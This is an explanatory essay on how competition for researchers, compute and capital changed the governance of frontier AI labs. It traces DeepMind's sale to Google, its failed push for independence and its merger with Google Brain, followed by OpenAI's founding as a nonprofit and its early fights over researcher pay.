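# How competition for talent, compute and capital changed the governance and missions of frontier AI labs

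## What AI labs compete for and how they are governed

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab. Several of their founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work, although each lab has its own definition. These founders expected AGI to give great power to whoever controlled it, so some of them chose unusual rules about who would control it.

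Few of those rules have lasted unchanged. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders later tried to win back some independence. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit company in 2019 and reorganised its ownership in October 2025. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, is preparing to go public. AI became far more expensive to build over the same years, and competition for money, computing power and people was part of what forced the labs to change. But founders also fought over who would be in charge, some people stood to become rich, and some changed their minds about what AI research requires. It is hard to tell from outside which of these causes led a lab to adopt a new legal structure.

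### Researchers, compute and capital

Compute means the processors, data centres and electricity that labs use to train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why labs need so much of it in an email of 12 June 2017, which OpenAI (2024) later published. A lab can use a large cluster of processors to run many experiments side by side, or to finish one big experiment quickly by spreading it across many machines. Until shortly before the email, only the first use was practical, so Google could run more experiments than a university group but not bigger ones, and the university group could keep up. Then engineers learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) on a single experiment, which could be a hundred times larger than one machine could manage in similar time. Sutskever credited 95% of progress to running big experiments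 quickly, and estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times.

Sutskever's case for moving quickly, in an email of 12 July, was mostly about people. He wrote that breakthroughs had tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of what they were trying if a run takes much longer, and they pick a bigger model if it takes less. The hardware a lab owns therefore limits how large an idea it can test in about a week.

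Hardware costs money, and donors and investors prefer to fund labs that have results. Sutskever expected funding needs to grow in "lockstep with increased magnitude of results". Results depend on researchers, and in the same email he described OpenAI as "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". Researchers like to work at labs that get results. Elon Musk, another co-founder and the main early donor, had asked in February 2016 for a significant achievement within six to nine months. It had to be enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice", but not necessarily a great breakthrough. A lab that runs short of talent, compute or capital will probably soon run short of the other two.

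Researchers also care about things other than GPUs. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025), which includes a case study of OpenAI, credits the lab's nonprofit mission with helping it hire top researchers, including Sutskever. The paper mostly asserts this without demonstrating it, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, a legal form that deters investors may also help a lab recruit staff.

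Spending on computing has grown enormously since 2017. In July of that year, OpenAI had 600 GPUs and Sutskever wanted 5,000, for at most $12 million of equipment. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, expects capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) of $195–205 billion in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). That is more than 16,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since OpenAI then had 55 people and Alphabet also buys machines to rent to cloud customers. Still, Alphabet's finance chief said the vast majority of its second-quarter capital spending went on technical infrastructure, about 60% of that on servers, according to w.media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet's 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion*. Sutskever's 2017 guess that all the hardware for AGI could cost less than $10 billion may be a better yardstick. Alphabet's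 capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

Alphabet's capital spending is not unusual among the largest technology companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for the year. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

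Even these companies can't pay for all of this out of current income. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter came to 121% of the cash its business generated, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Independent labs have no search revenue to draw on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years, so the total is far more than one year's cost, but it still has to be financed.

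### Who decides, and what they can offer

A lab's governance is essentially a question of who has the final say over what it builds, releases and spends, and who can remove that person. The answer depends a good deal on the lab's legal form. Legal form also affects what the lab can offer the investors and employees it wants to attract, especially whether it can offer equity, or an ownership share.

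| Form | Who has the final say | What investors can get | What staff can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | A board that answers to no shareholders | No return; donors give the money away | Salary, no equity |
| Ordinary corporation | A board that shareholders elect | Equity, with or without votes | Salary and equity |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Usually a board that shareholders elect, with a duty to weigh a public purpose | Equity, with or without votes | Salary and equity |
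| Capped-profit company (OpenAI from 2019) | The board of the nonprofit above it | Returns up to a fixed multiple of the investment | Salary and a share of the capped profits |
| Division of a larger firm | The parent's executives and board | Shares in the parent | Salary and shares in the parent |

As the table shows, a nonprofit has no shares to sell. OpenAI's founders saw this difficulty before they announced the lab. Their 2015 plan involved paying researchers partly in stock of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that co-founder Sam Altman then ran.

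An ordinary corporation can sell as many shares as investors will buy. Issuing new shares usually dilutes existing owners, meaning that they hold a smaller percentage of the company, but a company can raise money without giving up votes. Meta plans to introduce a new class of listed shares without votes in January 2027. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), the shares are to help pay for investment, acquisitions and staff while preserving the existing voting structure. That structure gives Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, most of the votes. Needing capital therefore does not by itself force a founder to give up control, at least when the business is attractive enough to investors.

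Several labs have chosen to be PBCs, a corporate form whose rules require less than its name suggests. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, directors of an ordinary corporation may consider other people's interests only where doing so serves the stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, PBC directors must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

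Enforcement is weak. The public whom the company promises to benefit has no claim against the directors. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is a low bar. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, which means $2 billion of stock in a private company worth $100 billion. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough, so listing makes a suit far easier to bring. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require it to report publicly.

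A company can also leave the public benefit corporation (PBC) form fairly easily. Cooley notes that since 2020 a Delaware company has not needed a supermajority of stockholders to convert into or out of it. PBC status therefore lets directors put the mission ahead of profit but does very little to make them do so. Who picks the directors matters more. Anthropic has given part of that power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company.

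A division of a larger firm does not have to find investors and gets its compute from the parent, but it must compete with other divisions for that compute. In 2017, Sutskever had heard that when Google Brain, Google's in-house research group, ran its neural networks, it used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. This is hearsay from a competitor, but such things do happen inside large firms.

### How competition can change who decides

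Competition changes a lab's governance most directly through the conditions investors attach to their money. Someone who puts billions into a lab can ask for board seats, a right to be consulted before major decisions, or a different legal form. A lab with other offers can refuse, but one that is about to run out of cash mostly can't. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, describes a July 2026 ruling that shows how much investors can gain this way. A privately held public benefit corporation needed capital and took it from two existing investors, on terms that would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85% once their debt converted into shares. Other stockholders sued, but the court dismissed their claims because they had not properly challenged the directors' decision as uninformed or self-interested.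 The company could keep the exact wording of the public purpose in its charter while most of its ownership moved to the two investors.

Large commitments may also change how willing a board is to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital behind the labs "bets on speed" and so prevents them from slowing down. They cite the size of the commitments but no case of an investor stopping a lab from pausing, so their claim is best treated as a sensible hypothesis. The mechanism is clear, though. A lab that owes years of payments for data centres must earn the revenue to meet them, so any delay to a new model costs it more than it would cost a lightly funded lab.

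Staff have a different sort of power. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it cannot make researchers work for the successor, and their threats to resign are believable when rivals are eager to hire them, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023. Employees who hold equity also have a personal interest in a structure that lets them sell it. But staff can also push a lab to keep its mission, since people who joined for that mission may leave if they think the lab has dropped it.

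Compute suppliers can also gain influence over a lab without voting rights. Much of the public evidence comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), in which staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, examined three partnerships. By January 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The labs had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". The labs got discounted compute, and the suppliers got equity, rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation rights, exclusivity, and access to the labs' intellectual property and financial data. Moving to another cloud can mean breaking a contract and reworking software, so these ties get harder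 to undo with time. All three suppliers also build their own AI models, so a lab can end up buying its most important input from a competitor that has access to its financial data.

Finally, leaders can point to a rival to justify a choice, whether or not the rival had much to do with it. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI to Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, with the comment, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed the same day and proposed a for-profit company from 2018. But Brockman's messages of 13 July, which OpenAI also published, show that all three already doubted whether the nonprofit was still the right structure, so China's plan cannot have started that conversation. Musk may have been sincerely worried about China, but the worry also helped the case for a change.

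### Telling competition apart from other motives

Four other explanations recur in the history of these labs. People may have wanted money for themselves. They may have wanted control, either for its own sake or because they trusted nobody else with AGI. They may have distrusted one another and built structures to guard against a particular colleague. Or they may have sincerely come to believe that the technology needed something their organisation could not supply.

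The change of belief is the hardest to separate from competition. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk by email that powerful ideas come from top people, and that massive clusters "play a less important role". Sixteen months later he held that almost all progress depended on big, fast experiments. This was a real change of mind, made for a technical reason and written down years before anyone sued. But the new belief was alarming largely because of Google Brain, a competitor that Sutskever estimated had around 100,000 GPUs. He also had a reason to stress hardware, because the July 2017 email was partly a request for funds and Musk, the main donor, was one of its two recipients.

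Documents from the time are the best evidence available, but it matters who was writing to whom and what they wanted. The offers people turned down are also useful evidence. If a lab badly needs capital and its leaders refuse a rich backer over voting rights, as OpenAI's other founders say they did with Musk in 2017, the need for capital can't be the whole explanation. Nor can it fully explain why a founder would ask for more votes than any investor has demanded.

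Comparing labs provides another check on how much competition explains their governance. Frontier labs all face roughly the same prices for chips and researchers, yet Google DeepMind is a division, Meta is an ordinary corporation controlled by its founder, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust. Shared pressure cannot explain these differences, though it can explain why none of these labs now depends on donations. This check is rough because there are only a handful of labs, and founders of one have often come from another and brought its lessons and grudges with them.

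Many of the people who supply the evidence have a stake in how others read it. OpenAI released the 2017 emails in December 2024, while it was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, under the title "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit" and with passages blacked out. Musk runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI. The emails are good evidence of what the senders wrote on a given day, but poorer evidence of what the founders generally thought, because OpenAI chose which to publish. OpenAI's commentary between the emails is advocacy. Court witnesses testify under oath, but they are recalling events years later with a great deal of money at stake. The FTC staff had no such interest and could compel the companies to answer, but they had to combine or anonymise much of what they learned to protect trade secrets, so their findings often don't show which lab accepted which terms.

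## DeepMind's sale to Google and its attempt to regain independence, 2014–2025

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders obtained promises meant to keep AGI out of Google's sole control. They later spent years asking for a separate legal structure but did not get one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own research group.

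### Why the founders sold

Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed Google's money. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026), venture capitalists had gone back on their funding commitments by January 2014, leaving too little for Hassabis's plan to "get a shitload of computers and solve intelligence". But Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for the magazine 1843, reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a business in which the company would design games to pay for research.

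This account is the stronger of the two because Hodson spoke to 25 sources, though most were anonymous. But both could be largely right, because a company of about 50 people can have enough money for salaries and far too little for the computers its founder wants. DeepMind had raised just £2 million in an early funding round, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Venture funds also usually want to sell their stakes within several years, and nobody could promise AGI that soon. Google had a large cash flow and many computers, and Hassabis expected to use both without losing control of the lab.

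The buyers mostly wanted DeepMind's people. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told MIT Technology Review at the time that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He estimated that about a dozen worked at DeepMind, and thought this was the main reason Google bought the company. If he was right, Google paid roughly $50 million per expert, although it also got the software and the rest of the staff.

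Facebook was competing for the same researchers. It had set up a deep-learning group in September 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, perhaps the field's best-known scientist, to run it. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind but lost to Google. According to *Supremacy*, Olson's book about the rivalry between Hassabis and Sam Altman, the founders had already declined an offer from Elon Musk when Google's first email arrived. Musk's alarm at Google's success later helped bring about OpenAI.

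Reported prices range from $500 million, in Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*, to $650 million, in 24/7 Wall St. Hodson puts the price at $600 million, with a 5,000% return for early investors and stock worth perhaps £100 million for Hassabis, so the founders had a personal reason to sell. Hodson thinks Hassabis cares about money only as a means to the research, which fits with his staying on for years after the sale, but Hassabis refused to be interviewed for the article.

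### The safety conditions

Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Hassabis has said in interviews that a second condition barred military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

Hodson reported that the ethics board was backed by a contract. A person familiar with the sale said Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. According to this person, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it. The same person considered the agreement solid legal protection. But this is one anonymous source's description of a secret document, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it.

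Even if the description is accurate, the agreement left Google a lot of room and could have stayed in force for a decade without ever constraining it. Nothing in Hodson's account suggests that it covered the lab's budget, its staffing or the products Google might build from research that fell short of AGI. The board's main power would also have taken effect only after somebody decided that AGI, which labs define differently, had arrived.

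Still, the founders got better terms than most companies get from a buyer, and competition probably helped them. Google was bidding against Facebook for a small group of researchers who could easily have found work elsewhere, so it had good reason to accept unusual terms, especially ones that would not burden it for years.

The ethics board doesn't seem to have done much. Its membership was still secret in 2019, although a source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders sat on it. Later histories describe a single meeting with outside advisers, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that by 2021 the plan was for an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives to review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this board inherited any powers from the 2014 agreement, but with mostly Google executives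 as members, it could hardly serve as a check on Google.

More is known about a different oversight body, at DeepMind Health. Suleyman started this division in 2016 to build Streams, an app to warn doctors when a hospital patient was getting worse. The work required patient records, so he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that it provided "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, since members were free to speak in public.

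But the panel could not decide who owned the project. In November 2018, five days after news of a new Google Health division, DeepMind announced that its health team would join it. Partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, so many people saw the move as a broken promise. DeepMind replied that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for other products. That may well have been true, but it did not settle who was in charge. Google had taken over a whole division run by a founder because it wanted its health work in one place, a reason that had little to do with compute.

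### The talks about a separate structure

DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for years over a new legal structure. Their ideas included a partial spin-out and, according to Singh, a legal form used by nonprofit groups. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. According to accounts of the talks, the effort was code-named Project Mario, and one proposed form was called a "global interest company", roughly a company with obligations to the world as well as to its shareholders.

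The founders had some bargaining power. Many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would much rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google very good publicity. AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and in 2018 AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins more accurately than competing methods. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, also sympathised with Hassabis. Page once said that the whole point of Google was to found an AI company.

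DeepMind's accounts weakened its case for independence. In 2017 the lab spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million overall. It billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for services such as making data centres cheaper to cool, and some Google insiders thought even those savings were exaggerated. A partly independent DeepMind would still have needed Alphabet to cover its losses and lend it computers, so the founders were in effect asking Alphabet to keep funding the lab while giving up final control over it.

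They also had no good alternative. Researchers unhappy with Google could go to Facebook and be well paid, but Facebook was also a company with shareholders and products. Threatening to leave was useful for getting better pay or more research freedom, but less useful for getting a nonprofit structure, because no rival with comparable resources was offering one. Few people left. Hodson counted three AI engineers who had gone in early 2019. A source close to DeepMind said that Alphabet had also delayed the founders' earn-outs by two years, so they had to wait longer before they could leave with all their money from the sale.

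The founders' position got worse in December 2019. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, took over. The same week, DeepMind (2019) announced that Suleyman was leaving and that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, a vice president of research, were leading much of its work.

Google ended the talks in April 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported this the next month, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces the opening of its story. According to the Journal, Google thought independence made little sense after it had put so much money into the lab. Independence would also have weakened Google's hold on researchers whom its competitors badly wanted. The Journal presented the refusal as part of a wider effort by technology giants to tighten their control over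 AI research.

Google refused DeepMind its independence about nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fear of ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the race to sell AI to the public, therefore can't have been the reason. Ordinary reluctance to give away an expensive asset explains the refusal well enough, though general competition for AI researchers may have played a part.

### The merger with Google Brain

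ChatGPT changed what Google wanted from DeepMind. After its release, Hassabis said "This is wartime," according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain into a new unit, Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

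Google's official reasons for the merger were similar. In *Google DeepMind*, the announcement by Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai told employees that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". He also said that the new unit would build AI more safely and responsibly, but did not explain how a merger would help. Hassabis, in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, wrote that the work now needed "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. Merging the two labs also meant that Google could stop dividing its researchers and processors between competing projects.

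Both groups gave up some independence in the merger. Brain ceased to exist separately, and its researchers came under Hassabis. Jeff Dean, the senior figure on Google's side, became chief scientist and reported to Pichai. He had a large say over technical direction but did not lead the combined unit. DeepMind lost its distance from Google's business. It had been one of Alphabet's "other bets", which are run separately from Google. Now Pichai expected its research to "help power the next generation of our products and services", and a vice president of product joined Hassabis's leadership team.

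Hassabis also announced a new Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Five of the unit's leaders, including Hassabis, would choose its members from within the organisation. The board was meant to help Google's researchers build AGI, whereas the founders had bargained in 2014 for a board that could have limited Google's control over it.

The merger was only partly a defeat for Hassabis, who did not get the autonomy he had asked for but took command of nearly all of Google's most advanced AI work, including Gemini, the family of models with which Google answered ChatGPT. A year later, Pichai announced in Google's *Building for our AI future* that he was moving more model-building teams into the unit and reorganising Google's AI infrastructure, partly for "smarter compute allocation". By the end of 2025 Gemini was good enough to cause a "code red" at OpenAI, according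 to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). An independent DeepMind with a fraction of the hardware would have struggled to build models that good.

Product work took resources away from research. In January 2026 Hassabis told Semafor that "you've also got to balance serving with training". Serving a model means running it for customers, which uses many of the same processors that researchers want for the next model.

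Google DeepMind also began to publish less. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts a Financial Times report on the company's new publication rules, which included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current chatbots, in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, so Google had reason to become more careful.

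DeepMind had never been entirely open. By 2019, researchers were complaining to Hodson about layers of internal approval. At that time the lab feared that talk of AGI would frighten the public, but after ChatGPT it worried about helping competitors.

Holding back papers to stay ahead of rivals may have made it harder for Google to keep researchers. Zeki, a firm that tracks the movement of technical staff, found that in the year to August 2026 a quarter of those who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers told Fortune (2026) that the stricter publication rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for scientists. This is a guess based on timing, and Google's models were also running late in 2026, which gave people another reason to leave.

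### The pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google published a set of AI principles, apparently in response to a staff revolt over its work on Project Maven, a US defence programme (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*). Quartz reported that the company promised to "not pursue" certain uses of AI, including weapons. The list also included some surveillance technology. This promise applied to all of Google, whereas the founders' 2014 condition covered only DeepMind's technology, which was hard to identify after the merger.

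Google removed the pledge in February 2025. The new principles commit Google to "appropriate human oversight" and to respecting widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they do not rule out any weapon by name (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology in everyday use and that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks. They also said that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership", that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

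The post does not mention that the pledge had been removed, and its argument does not fully justify removing it. One can believe that democracies should lead in AI and still think that a particular company should stay out of weapons, as Google had apparently thought for seven years. The argument also concerns competition between countries, which is different from the race with OpenAI for customers and researchers. No investor is reported to have demanded the change as a condition of funding, and Google did not need defence contracts to pay for its data centres. Google may have sincerely changed its view about national security, or it may not have wanted to leave the defence market to others, and either motive would have led to the same decision.

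Hassabis put his name to it, although he had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling the company. Some staff still opposed military work, and Fortune (2026) lists employees' anger over defence contracts among the lab's troubles in 2026.

### Whether the sale or the need for compute decided it

According to Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, Olson thinks Hassabis and Altman both had a vision of a world-changing technology, but corporate interests "corralled" them into making a commercial product. Mallaby, who views DeepMind's arrangement with Google more favourably, told Axios that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue long-range research for years without worrying much about revenue, and that this led to major discoveries. Mallaby also thinks people underrated how competitive Hassabis was. If so, Google may not have had to push him very hard to make commercial products.

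The founders gave up control of DeepMind in 2014. From then on Alphabet was the only shareholder, and it could dismiss the managers, cut the budget or reorganise the lab. The founders were left with a contract about a technology that did not yet exist, their staff's loyalty and Page's goodwill. In practice, DeepMind was free as long as Google saw no reason to interfere. Google had a minor reason in 2018, over health care, and a very strong one after ChatGPT's release.

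DeepMind's dependence on Google's money and compute also made the sale almost impossible to reverse. DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A lab that could cover its own costs might have found outside investors and bought its independence, or at least credibly threatened to.

If the founders had not sold, a games business might have supported 50 researchers, but not the clusters that frontier models came to need within a few years. DeepMind would eventually have had to find another rich backer, possibly Musk or Facebook, whose terms might have been better or worse. It could at least have tried to make several backers compete, which it could no longer do once Google owned it.

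In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. Hassabis had always insisted that DeepMind stay in London, but Kavukcuoglu works from California. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a memo in which Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that the change would leave more time for "the big picture". Axios also noted that the flagship model was months late and that Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

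Jeff Dean left Google the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. He told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. By leaving, Dean gained a freedom close to what DeepMind's founders had wanted for their own lab. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

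## The founding of OpenAI as a nonprofit rival to Google, 2015–2016

Sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman proposed a rival. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman suggested that his investment firm, Y Combinator (YC), start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the staff would earn "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court record of Musk's later lawsuit.

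Altman's argument for a rival to Google left out some steps. Even if nobody can stop AI, a new lab might bring it sooner, because Google would have to hurry to stay ahead. And a rival that won would be an improvement only if it behaved better than Google. Altman tried to deal with the second problem in an email of 24 June, which proposed that five people govern the lab: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant in hard cases. Altman did not say who could remove them. Musk replied, "Agree on all", and neither man discussed whether the new lab would speed up AI development.

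### Musk, Page and Hassabis

Musk gave a different account in April 2026, when he testified that OpenAI essentially came out of a conversation with Google's Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. He said Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time and "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

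Musk's quarrel with Page probably did matter to him, but it can't fully explain why OpenAI was founded. His biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, two years before OpenAI. Altman made the first approach in 2015, and his email mentions Google but not Page. Musk was also suing OpenAI when he gave this account, and saying he had started the lab for humanity's sake helped his case.

Musk's emails from the time are mostly about DeepMind. On 19 February 2016, in an email OpenAI later disclosed, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a real "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, reminded Musk of his fear that DeepMind's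 Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and wrote that they shared it.

Musk feared both Google's power over AGI and Hassabis's. DeepMind's founders were asking Google for independence during these years. Independence would have given Page less power over AGI and Hassabis more. Musk had already tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and only a separate lab would have addressed both of his fears.

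### Why a nonprofit

By 20 November 2015 Altman had a more definite plan. The lab would be a Delaware nonprofit called "YC AI". Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders to join them. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In June Altman had thought that whoever ran the team probably shouldn't sit on the governing board, and he did not explain why the new plan gave a seat to Sutskever, the lead scientist.

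Musk wanted the lab to be independent of YC. He wrote in an email that the structure "doesn't seem optimal", because a salary from a nonprofit combined with YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He thought it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp" (an ordinary American company) "with a parallel nonprofit". OpenAI has emphasized this email, and its lawyer asked Musk about it at the trial, according to PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026).

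Musk had no fixed attachment to a pure nonprofit, but his stated objection was about how to pay people. He wrote nothing about needing more capital than donors could give, which became the main argument in 2017. Altman had chosen YC stock because he wanted the researchers' financial upside to be "uncorrelated to what they build", so that nobody would get rich by rushing out a product. Musk seems to have preferred staff to have a stake in their own employer. Both views are reasonable, and Musk gave way. Eighteen days later he was drafting an announcement that said "the goal and the structure are right".

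The founders also knew that the nonprofit form helped with hiring. On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft announcement and explained that it should appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He hoped OpenAI could enter the field as a neutral group, on the side of humanity rather than of any company, and thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk also wanted the public to root for the lab, but on 8 December he said, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

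Musk's draft that day admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", and Altman kept the admission in his revision. In the announcement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December, the founders wrote instead that "the work is difficult". A launch-day copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, has the same wording, so this was not a later edit. They kept the next sentence from the drafts: "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." That sentence makes more sense after the admission of low pay, since the founders were asking researchers to care more about the mission than about money. Nobody recorded why they changed the wording, but they may not have wanted to advertise low pay when they were about to compete over salaries.

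### The contest over pay

That fight started before the announcement. On the morning of 11 December, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to kill the project. He said DeepMind had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference, and he wanted to raise everyone's pay immediately by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

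OpenAI had offered each member of the founding team a salary of $175,000. The day after the launch, it raised each offer by $100,000 and asked each member to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. The founders had named nine staff in the announcement, so the raises cost roughly $900,000 a year.

Brockman described the challenges OpenAI faced in an email to Musk on 21 February 2016, when the lab was making its first full-time offers since the launch.

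| Person | Employer or bidder | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 salary, plus 0.25% of YC's stock |
| New recruits | OpenAI | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 bonus that depended on performance |
| John Schulman, founding member | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 in all; he thought he could get $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba, founding member | Facebook's AI lab (spoken offer) | About $1.25 million a year |
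| Andrew Tulloch, candidate | Facebook (current job) | $800,000 a year, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow, candidate | Google (current job) | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year |
| Various researchers | Apple (offers) | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |

OpenAI had no shares of its own to offer, so it let recruits take the bonus in stock of its founders' other ventures, either YC or SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Brockman valued $125,000 of bonus at about 0.12% of YC. Staff could not sell that stock for eight years, so he discounted its eventual value by 20% for each year of waiting. This left about 17% of the eventual value, so $125,000 in 2016 corresponded to roughly $750,000 after eight years. At the same rate, each founding team member's 0.25% was worth about $260,000 at the time. Brockman conceded that the larger number sounded better but was hard to value exactly.

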